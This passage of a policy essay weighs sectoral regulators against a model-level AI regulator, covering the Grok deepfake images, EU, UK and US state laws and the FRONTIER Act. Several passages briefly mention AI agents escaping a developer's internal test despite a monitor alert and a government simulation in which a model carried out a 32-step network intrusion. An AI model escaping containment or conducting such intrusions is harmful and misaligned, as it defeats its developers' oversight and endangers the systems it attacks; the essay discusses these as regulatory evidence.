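Most of the absurdity comes from one definition. If the bill had covered only final hiring decisions, or software that rejects applicants without human review, it would not have applied to the advertisement. Later in 2025, Texas enacted a narrower law that replaced the general duty to write impact assessments with bans on certain harmful uses. So the example is a stronger objection to a broad draft than to use-based rules in general.

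Still, Ball and Ramakrishnan report that at least a dozen states had considered bills with the same basic framework, so the breadth was not just one legislator's accident. Lawmakers who don't know which use will cause trouble have a reason to write the definition broadly, and the same difficulty with forecasting supports premise 2.

A rule's total cost also depends on how many companies it covers. Suppose 100,000 employers each spend $5,000 on an assessment, while ten developers each spend $10 million on safety tests. The employers' rule costs $500 million in total and the developers' rule costs $100 million, although each developer pays far more than each employer. These figures are invented, and the two rules would prevent different harms, so the comparison doesn't show which is better value, but it does show that regulating use is not necessarily cheaper. According to the International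 Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, most state legislative activity on AI does not concern how companies build AI systems, so employers and other users have more reason than developers to worry about badly drafted bills.

### Users whom nobody supervises

A use-based rule works best on licensed users whom a regulator can find and penalise. A hospital that ignores the rule can lose its licence, but a fraudster abroad has no licence, and a hostile state's hackers may have their government's protection.

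The comparison with hammers assumes that the police can find the attacker. They often can when the weapon is a hammer, but one person with an AI model can attack thousands of people from a country that will not extradite him. A sectoral regulator normally has time to prepare because companies are slow to adopt AI. It can't count on that delay with an attacker, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, doesn't have to go through the same adoption process.

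Defences near the target can partly make up for a regulator's lack of control over attackers. For example, a regulator that can't control a fraudster can still make the bank block his payments. But this works only where somebody supervises the target and the target can defend itself.

The company running the model is sometimes the only party that can see what the fraudster is doing and that a regulator can supervise. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that misuse is much easier to detect by reviewing hundreds of requests from one account than by judging each request as it arrives, and they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. This requirement would apply to a kind of computer service, whatever sector the victims were in, so no existing sectoral regulator would be the obvious enforcer. The rule would also not cover anyone running a copied model on their own machine.

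### The images made with Grok

The sexualised images that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, should be an easy case for sectoral regulation, because both sides of the argument would expect existing law to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that distributing child sexual abuse material is already illegal, and a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, says Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

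In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Some of the victims were children. She cites a campaign group's estimate, based on a sample, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. A separate study by AI Forensics used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those showed women. An image of a person in a swimsuit may be lawful, so the 53% figure doesn't measure how many images broke the law.

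Several communications regulators acted within weeks.

| Authority | Power it used | First steps in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocking of online services | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January | Both restored access by early February |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January | No ruling by 14 October |
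| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Ordered X to preserve documents in early January and opened formal proceedings on 26 January | No decision by 3 December |

Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, reports that Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and ask a court to have the site blocked in Britain. Before ruling, it had to give X a provisional decision and a chance to respond. By October the case had reached the decision stage, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), nine months after it opened.

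X acted before there was a ruling, limiting the image tool to paying users on 9 January and announcing a few days later that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. The News International reports further limits on Grok and changes to X's age checks. Pressure from regulators and the public probably contributed to these changes, and it's not clear that a model-level regulator would have got a faster response.

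Existing law also required platforms to assess risks before harm occurred. Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. The EU imposes a similar duty on the largest platforms, but according to Vergnolle, X's risk reports never assessed Grok. She asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or only better enforcement of the rules it has. On this evidence, better enforcement might have prevented much of the harm on X.

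The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* notes that Ofcom was initially looking into xAI as well as X. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The Act mostly covers services where people share content with each other, and someone using a chatbot alone isn't sharing anything. Ofcom could therefore investigate X but not the standalone service, even though the same model could make the same image on either. The British government said it would change the law.

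Since 2 December 2026, a new EU law has also banned AI tools that create sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said it was "not nearly enough" to remove images after the harm had occurred. The ban is based on what a tool does rather than how capable its model is, but it applies to the tool's provider before anyone shares an image. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

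Ofcom's pressure on X could change the model's behaviour because X and xAI had merged in 2025. If X had rented its image generator from an unrelated company, Ofcom could have made X stop offering it, but the developer could have kept selling it to others. Authorities whose powers cover every industry could act against xAI directly. California's attorney general sent it a cease-and-desist letter in January, and Britain's data protection regulator began investigating both companies in February.

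### Biotechnology as a precedent

The United States has divided a general technology among existing agencies before. Under the Coordinated Framework of 1986, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates genetically engineered plants that might be pests, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides, including those that a plant makes itself, and the FDA regulates food and drugs. The framework was meant to regulate products rather than the technique used to make them. It worked well for a papaya engineered to resist a virus that was ruining Hawaii's crop. All three agencies reviewed the papaya, and farmers had seeds by 1998. But the division left a gap in 2011, when the company Scotts made a lawn grass that could survive a common weedkiller. USDA's authority depended on a possible plant pest. The makers of earlier engineered grasses had used genetic material from one, but Scotts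 had not, so the department said it had no authority over the grass. USDA rewrote its rules in 2020 to judge plants by their traits, but a federal court struck down the new version in 2024, more than a decade after the department had recognized the gap.

### Which risks sectoral regulators can handle

The objection holds for only some risks. Sectoral regulators can probably handle a risk if someone can see the harm in time to limit it, the party that causes it can undo it or pay for it, and someone already supervises that party. The table applies these conditions to five examples.

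| Example | Visible in time? | Reversible? | Is the party that causes it supervised? | Best place to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's model unfairly rejects loan applicants | Yes, if the supervisor compares the bank's decisions | Mostly, since the bank can reconsider and pay compensation | Yes | The bank, through its supervisor |
| People make sexualised images with Grok | Yes, within days | No, because others may keep copies | The platform is, but most users are not | The platform, and the image tool before release |
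| A foreign gang uses AI for phishing | Often only after the money has gone | Sometimes, if a bank can recover the money | No | The targets, and companies that host models |
| A model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen | Perhaps not until people fall ill | No | Usually not | DNA suppliers first, then the developer |
| Agents escape from a developer's internal test | Often only to the developer | Depends on what they do | Not as a tester of AI | The developer |

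A risk that fails one of the conditions doesn't automatically need a model-level regulator. The phishing case fails the third condition, but better protection at banks may still be the most useful response. The pathogen case fails all three, but the best first step may be a rule for companies that sell DNA.

The conditions also depend on how regulators behave. If a bank's supervisor never compares the loan decisions, unfair rejections can continue for years, because each applicant sees only her own. The last example is harder to assign to a sectoral regulator, because the victim's regulator may hear of an escape only from the developer, as happened with the Medicare portal, or not at all.

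## The objection that a model-level agency would lack domain knowledge

A model-level regulator with powers over developers seems useful when agents escape from a developer's internal test, because the developer may be the only party able to act. Critics doubt that the regulator would know enough to use those powers well. The FDA's reviewers specialize in medicines, but a model-level regulator would have to judge a product that doctors, programmers, lenders and schoolchildren all use, and nobody understands every field involved.

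### What specialists know

Domain knowledge includes knowing which failures matter. Many medicines slightly raise a patient's liver enzymes, usually without harm. If bilirubin, a waste product the liver normally clears, also rises and nothing else explains it, roughly one patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. Under FDA guidance, even two such patients in a drug's trials are a strong warning. Someone who didn't know this would see two sick people among thousands and might approve the drug.

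Regulators also need to know how much failure to accept. In aviation, a fault that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't check this by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so they measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often such a fault would occur. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10).

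Even an agency full of specialists can misjudge how pilots will respond to a fault. When Boeing assessed the 737 MAX, it assumed that a crew would respond to a fault in a new flight-control system within about four seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the aircraft. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, crews faced a confusing set of alarms and lost control, and 346 people died.

Specialists also know which tests to trust. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a car that survives a crash at 100 km/h. Engineers can expect it to survive a slower crash because they understand the physics. Engineers have no comparable theory of what makes a language model misbehave, so a model can pass a test and still act dangerously in daily use.

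Suppose a drug harms one patient in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999^3000), and the result is useful because later patients will resemble those in the trial. An evaluator could send a model 3,000 requests and see no dangerous answer, but an attacker will keep rewording the request he cares about until it works, rather than choosing requests at random.

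Weighing harm against benefit may be the hardest part of a model-level regulator's job. Drug reviewers accept nerve damage from a medicine that prolongs the lives of cancer patients, but would reject the same damage from a headache pill. A general-purpose model has thousands of benefits, and the regulator can't know what most of them are worth. The June suspension of Fable 5 showed the problem, since an order about hacking also cut off everyone who used the model for something else.

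### An FDA for frontier models

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether governments could regulate frontier models as they regulate new drugs. They call the drug system "approval regulation", meaning that a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order would not qualify, because it made developers report their tests but gave nobody the power to refuse a release.

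The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A company tests more thoroughly because it needs the regulator's consent. It also has a reason to be honest, since most of its future profits depend on drugs it has yet to submit.

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that let this system work for drugs, and find that frontier AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
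| The regulator can define the product | It is a molecule | Further training or new tools can change a model after approval |
| The regulator knows which companies to watch | Companies come forward to get approval | A few large developers are well known, but cheaper training could add many more |
| Tests measure known risks | Doctors have studied harms such as liver damage for decades | Researchers have no established indicators of catastrophic risk |
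| The regulator can see that tests are happening | Companies register a drug before human trials | Developers test in private and disclose results inconsistently |
| Unapproved products are hard to hide | Insurers and doctors mostly avoid them | Large training runs use noticeable amounts of computing power, but small or foreign projects may escape notice |

Carpenter and Ezell add that the other conditions are easier to meet when there is a manageable number of companies and when professions have their own standards. They think the worst mismatches are in enforcement and testing. Red-teaming can only test for what someone has imagined, and they compare it to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

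The objection uses premise 2 against premise 4. If nobody can forecast a new model's hazards well enough to assign it to a sector, a model-level regulator can't forecast them either, and may test for the wrong ones. But after the first unexpected hazard, it could keep examining the whole model, while a sectoral agency would be limited to hazards in its own sector.

Deciding when to require approval is also harder for AI. A drug shelved after failing its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but someone can steal an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. At that point the regulator would have no model to test, so it could judge only the company's plans.

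Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation is still possible. Under the law of 1906, the federal government could inspect and remove most drugs only after they were on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they worked in 1962. The drug system is also imperfect. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 five years later. But AI regulators may not have decades to learn, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that the most severe risks could occur first.

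Their analysis counts mainly against licensing, the most demanding form of premise 4. A duty to report incidents and a power to ask a judge to halt one dangerous model both need far fewer of these conditions.

### Who works at the existing bodies

Three public bodies already employ people to examine frontier models. The EU's AI Office is the only one that regulates developers. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test models that developers agree to share. Their experience is good evidence of whether governments can hire the right people, but weaker evidence of how those people would use legal powers.

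| Body | Staff | Money | Main specialisms | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 125 to 140, with roughly 40 on AI safety | About €46.5 million initially | Cybersecurity, law and policy | The EU's cybersecurity agency, a panel of 60 experts, contractors |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | £100 million initially, later about £66 million a year | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, safeguards, loss of control | The National Cyber Security Centre, defence scientists, the Home Office |
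| US CAISI | Part of NIST's workforce | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons | The Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories, the National Security Agency, health and homeland security officials |

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people. In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the whole office at around 125.

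The EU AI Office's safety and compliance units had 71 people between them in August, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities and has attracted some top technical talent, especially for its safety unit.

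These numbers are far smaller than the more than 60,000 bank examiners that Carpenter and Ezell count in the United States, but the country had about 4,700 insured banks at the time, or no more than 13 examiners per bank, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. For the EU, the narrow range of skills is probably a bigger problem than the headcount. The European Commission lists technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the office's staff, but no biologists or nuclear scientists (though some of the technology specialists may have that training).

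The office draws on outsiders for the domain knowledge it lacks. Its panel of independent experts advises on systemic risks and can send it "qualified alerts", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). In 2025 the office also invited bids worth about €9 million for help with testing, including for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

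The American arrangement suits the hazards in premise 3 best. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a task force with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. A tester without a security clearance can't know whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, but the Energy Department's laboratories employ people who can. A model-level body doesn't need expertise in every field that uses AI. If its job is limited to a few extreme hazards, governments already employ most of the specialists it needs.

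Experts still need access to the models they are supposed to test. *The New Indian Express* reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos after the US export control orders, and the Federal Reserve had a similar wait. According to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, *The New York Times* found that the AI Office was still building the technical expertise it needed for enforcement.

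### A simulated attack on a company

The British institute has built some of the most informative tests. One is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Counting steps was a good design choice, because a test that recorded only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero, and officials would have had no sign that models were already getting halfway through.

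To build this test, the institute needed people who knew how intruders move through a network and which steps are hard. That is domain knowledge in a field that matters to nearly every sector, and having each sectoral regulator hire its own team to repeat the work would be wasteful.

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no defenders trying to remove the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, based on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result is little evidence of whether it could sabotage a factory.

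The score also does not measure consequences. The same intrusion might make an accountancy firm lose a week's work and force a hospital to cancel operations. A health regulator knows which hospital systems keep patients alive and how long the wards can manage on paper. Bank supervisors know how real defenders perform, which the simulation does not show, because for years the Bank of England has had hired attackers test the live systems of important banks. Officials would need all of this knowledge to judge how dangerous Mythos Preview is.

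### What sectoral regulators know about AI

The same objection applies to sectoral regulators, which know their industries but may not understand the models those industries use. In a May 2025 report on AI in finance, the US Government Accountability Office found that the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA)'s guidance on managing model risks was limited in scope and detail. Unlike bank regulators, the NCUA also had no authority to examine the technology companies that supply the institutions it oversees.

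In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the regulators to run stress tests for shocks that AI might cause. The committee criticized their reluctance to act at least as much as their expertise, since a regulator can understand a technology well and still choose to wait.

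Staff shortages are a more direct sign of missing expertise. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data jobs advertised in civil service recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. Such a shortage makes it hard for a dozen regulators to each build a team of model testers. A central body would also be hard to staff, but it could at least lend its people to whichever regulator needs them.

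For extreme hazards, a model-level body's lack of knowledge about uses seems easier to fix than sectoral bodies' lack of knowledge about models. Governments have employed weapons and disease specialists for decades, but hardly any officials had tested a frontier model before 2023. This supports having a central team of testers. It doesn't by itself support giving that team powers over developers, since the British institute acquired its expertise without such powers.

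### Regulating how a company manages risk

A regulator needs less knowledge of each use if it regulates how a company looks for danger instead of setting technical limits itself. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends this approach, called management-based regulation, for foundation models (its term for general-purpose models). It compares such a model to a Swiss army knife whose maker can't list everything people will do with it.

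They find problems with each of the other kinds of rule. A regulator would have to foresee a model's uses to prescribe how developers must design it. A performance standard, such as a maximum error rate, works for a tool that checks legal citations, but it requires a defined problem and a way to measure performance. Disclosure depends on people understanding what companies publish. Liability applies only after the harm, and victims may struggle to prove which company caused it.

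Under management-based regulation, a company must write a plan for finding and controlling risks, carry it out, keep records and revise it as it learns. The regulator, or an outside auditor, checks the plan and whether the company follows it. American food safety rules for juice and seafood work this way. A processor must identify where contamination could get in, set limits at those points and record whether it kept to them, so an inspector doesn't need to know every recipe.

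A developer's plan might say that it will test whether each new model can help with pathogens, and that a score above 60% will delay release until stronger safeguards are ready. An inspector with no training in biology could discover that the company skipped the test, or that the model scored 64% and the company released it anyway. She could also notice that the manager who approves releases earns a bonus for meeting launch dates. But she would need a virologist to tell her whether 60% was a sensible limit or whether the questions were too easy.

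*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) relies on a similar division of labour. It assumes that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and adding specific rules over time. The AI Office's first formal demands for information, in late August 2026, fit this approach fairly well. In one set, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market.

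Companies may come to treat the plans as mere paperwork. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies' efforts may slacken if regulators stop paying attention. This seems to have happened with American state laws of the 1990s that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear, an economist who studied the laws, found that factories covered by them cut their releases more than others did, but the difference faded after about six years.

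After an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided to let the test continue. That decision was wrong, but an auditor with a checklist could have missed the error, since the company had a monitor, a response team and a record of the decision. Only someone who understood agents and computer intrusions was likely to notice it.

A regulator can guard against this by testing some of the company's claims. If a developer says its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, the regulator could try 300 such requests and expect about three to get through. If 12 got through, the claim would almost certainly be false, because a true claim would produce a result that bad less than once in 10,000 trials. Writing 300 realistic requests takes specialists, but a few specialists could check many companies this way.

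### Whether the agency would start regulating uses

A different worry is that a model-level regulator would begin with a few extreme hazards and end up regulating schools, law firms and clinics, which it doesn't understand. Dean Ball, who later wrote the case for entity-based rules with Ramakrishnan, made this argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024. He was criticizing California's SB 1047, which in an early version would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from developers.

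Ball imagines that catastrophes are rare and that the division's staff, with little to do beyond filing certificates, want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, some public schools close, and California's powerful teachers' unions ask legislators for help. The tutoring products run on frontier models that the division oversees, so legislators ask it to look into them. It finds that a developer's safety certificate is open to question, as most would be in a young field. It demands records or encourages a lawsuit, and the grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers.

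The bill would have made this easier, Ball notes, because the division could change the amount of computing power at which a modified version of a covered model came under the law. He saw nothing to stop it from setting a lower threshold for models used in education. (The legislature removed the division before passing the bill.)

This case is hypothetical, but each step is plausible, and the AI Office's remit has already grown. The office now oversees AI systems whose supplier also made the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that in November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people for its added duties. But EU legislators widened the remit openly, unlike the slow expansion that Ball describes.

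Political pressure can also narrow an agency's work. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites the US government's conversion of its AI safety institute into CAISI as a sign that a government's goals may not match safety goals. An agency that changes direction with each president may lose specialists who took years to recruit.

One of Ball's readers replied that having no agency could be worse, because legislators would respond to a scandal by passing a broader law in a panic, and whoever enforced it would face the same pressures. A small agency set up in advance might satisfy the demand for action.

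A statute could make drift harder in several ways:

- It could limit the agency to severe harm, such as many deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which would exclude a tutor that teaches fractions badly.
- It could keep the thresholds in the legislature's hands. California's 2025 law has a state department recommend changes to its definitions, and the legislature decides.
- It could make the agency refer problems with a particular use to the regulator for that sector.
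- It could limit what the agency may order, as well as why.

The last limit matters because the same model serves every use. In Ball's story, an official could point out that a child might ask the tutor how to make a bomb. This could count as a severe hazard, and an agency with broad powers could use it to keep the model out of schools. If the statute let the agency order only that the hazard be fixed, the developer would have to fix the safeguard and the tutoring could continue.

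Tight limits have a drawback if premise 2 is right. An agency that may consider only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks would have to ignore a new kind of danger until legislators amended the list. A limit based on the severity of harm would cover dangers that nobody had named, but somebody would have to judge how severe an unfamiliar danger was, probably with little evidence and under pressure from people with a stake in the answer.

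## How laws and bills divide the work between model-level and sectoral bodies

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. It set out five principles, among them safety, fairness and a way for people to challenge decisions, and asked bodies such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority to apply them in their own fields. The reasoning was that risk depends on how AI is used. In one of the paper's examples, a clothes shop's customer-service chatbot should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis. The principles had no legal force and gave regulators no new powers, so they affected a company only if its activities fell within an existing regulator's remit.

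In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the paper, the government conceded something very close to the weak reading. It accepted that, although some regulators could enforce existing laws against the developers, highly capable general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, so some risks might go unaddressed. It also noted that the law mostly applies to organisations that deploy AI, which may be badly placed to find or reduce the risks. The government thought every country would eventually have to legislate, and it sketched binding duties for the few companies that build the most capable models, but it wanted to understand the risks better first.

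The concession carries some weight because the government that made it had committed itself to sectoral regulation less than a year before.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later it had not introduced a bill, and the government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 did not list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. A regulator for all of AI would go further than premise 4, which requires only a body with powers over developers. It would also oversee police forces, employers and hospitals, whose uses of AI the existing regulators at least partly understand.

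Until Parliament acts, the AI Security Institute can test a model only if its developer agrees, and no general law requires developers to report that they have lost control of a model. Four regulators, including Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, settle overlaps through a voluntary forum. The forum helps when two of them have power over the same company, but it did not help with Grok's standalone service, which Ofcom found it could not investigate.

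### The European Union's two levels

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises the companies that develop general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most uses of AI.

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, give downstream developers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers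 just as capable.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream developer also acquires these duties if its further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Someone who removes a model's safeguards by training it on a few thousand examples uses far less than that, and so doesn't acquire them.

For uses of AI, the Act lists high-risk fields such as hiring and credit, and relies mostly on existing supervisors. Medical device authorities still oversee medical devices, and financial supervisors oversee the AI systems that banks use in their financial services.

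If the model that overlooks the word "no" reached a European hospital inside a clinical tool, the national authority could act against the tool's maker once the high-risk duties apply. If the authority can't finish its investigation without information about the underlying model that it has been unable to get, it can ask the AI Office, which can compel the developer to provide the information and must pass it on within 30 days. The FDA has no equivalent body to ask. The AI Office can also enforce the duties on documentation and demand safeguards when it finds a serious systemic risk, but it can't order a developer to repair every ordinary fault. A tendency to misread allergies may not count as a serious systemic risk, so the developer might still be free to leave the model as it is.

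When a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Act lets the AI Office supervise both, so two authorities don't have to question the company about the same fault. The Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, expanded this role and extended it to AI built into the largest online platforms. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus left out products covered by older safety laws, such as medical devices, and the member states also wanted national authorities to keep supervising fields such as law enforcement and finance.

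Under this rule, the AI Office would supervise a company that sells software for ranking job applicants if the company made its own model, while a national authority would supervise a company that sells nearly identical software but rents its model. The AI Office would then need to know about hiring, the kind of domain knowledge it is short of.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Its first formal step was to demand information in late August. For models on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

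The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk uses, to December 2027 for fields such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So for at least 16 months the EU can enforce its model-level rules but not most of its use-based rules. Critics who think regulators should handle harm where it appears would have preferred the opposite order.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but nobody in the state government can stop a release under this law.

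New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a frontier model safety bill. In Utah, a similar bill, HB 286, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 had the same two thresholds as California's law but would have required incident reports to go to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence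 Policy.

Colorado, meanwhile, has scaled back its use-based rules. Its 2024 AI Act covered consequential decisions in fields such as hiring and lending, but on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

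### A model-level office inside a banking department

New York's financial regulator will oversee frontier developers. Whether this is a counterexample to the argument depends on what brings a company under the regulator's authority. The regulator supervises banks because they do banking business in New York, but it will oversee frontier developers because of their models and revenue, even if they have never sold anything to a bank. The legislature had to pass a new statute to make this possible, as one would expect if premise 1 is true.

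The choice of agency hardly affects which companies the law covers. New York mostly uses an existing agency to house the work, California sends its reports to an emergency agency, and Utah would have used an AI policy office, but all three legislatures wrote almost the same criteria for coverage.

Placing the AI office inside the Department of Financial Services may affect how well it works. The department already receives cybersecurity reports from banks, on a 72-hour deadline, and knows how to question reluctant companies. But the office will compete for money and attention with the supervision of banks and insurers, and would probably lose out after a bank failure. A defender of existing institutions can fairly cite New York as evidence that a state doesn't need a new agency, but not that existing agencies already had enough power.

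### The federal FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Obernolte's office presented it as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bill sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

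| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework, register, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
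| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Retain a licensed outside assessor, with access to its unredacted records at any time |

Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the assessors. The bill allows 180 days for three sets of rules, which is very little for an office that doesn't yet exist. A draft published in June gave most of this work to the director of CAISI, along with $100 million a year for three years. The July bill creates the new post in its list of definitions and authorises no budget for it.

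A yearly auditor checks whether a developer did what its framework promised, while an outside assessor checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which an inspector without specialist training could not judge. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets assessors hire subcontractors for specialised work and provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise the Under Secretary on licences, so domain knowledge would come mostly from outside the government.

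The developer chooses and pays its assessor, as companies do with financial auditors, so an assessor might want to please its client. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest. It also takes away an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An assessor could protect itself by recommending every fix it can think of, though a developer would then struggle to tell which ones mattered.

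Safeguards are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits and has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which is a cost of $1 billion if the assessor values a life at $10 million, so the model passes easily. But if the true chance is one in 100, the expected cost is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability to within a factor of 100, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

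### Emergency orders

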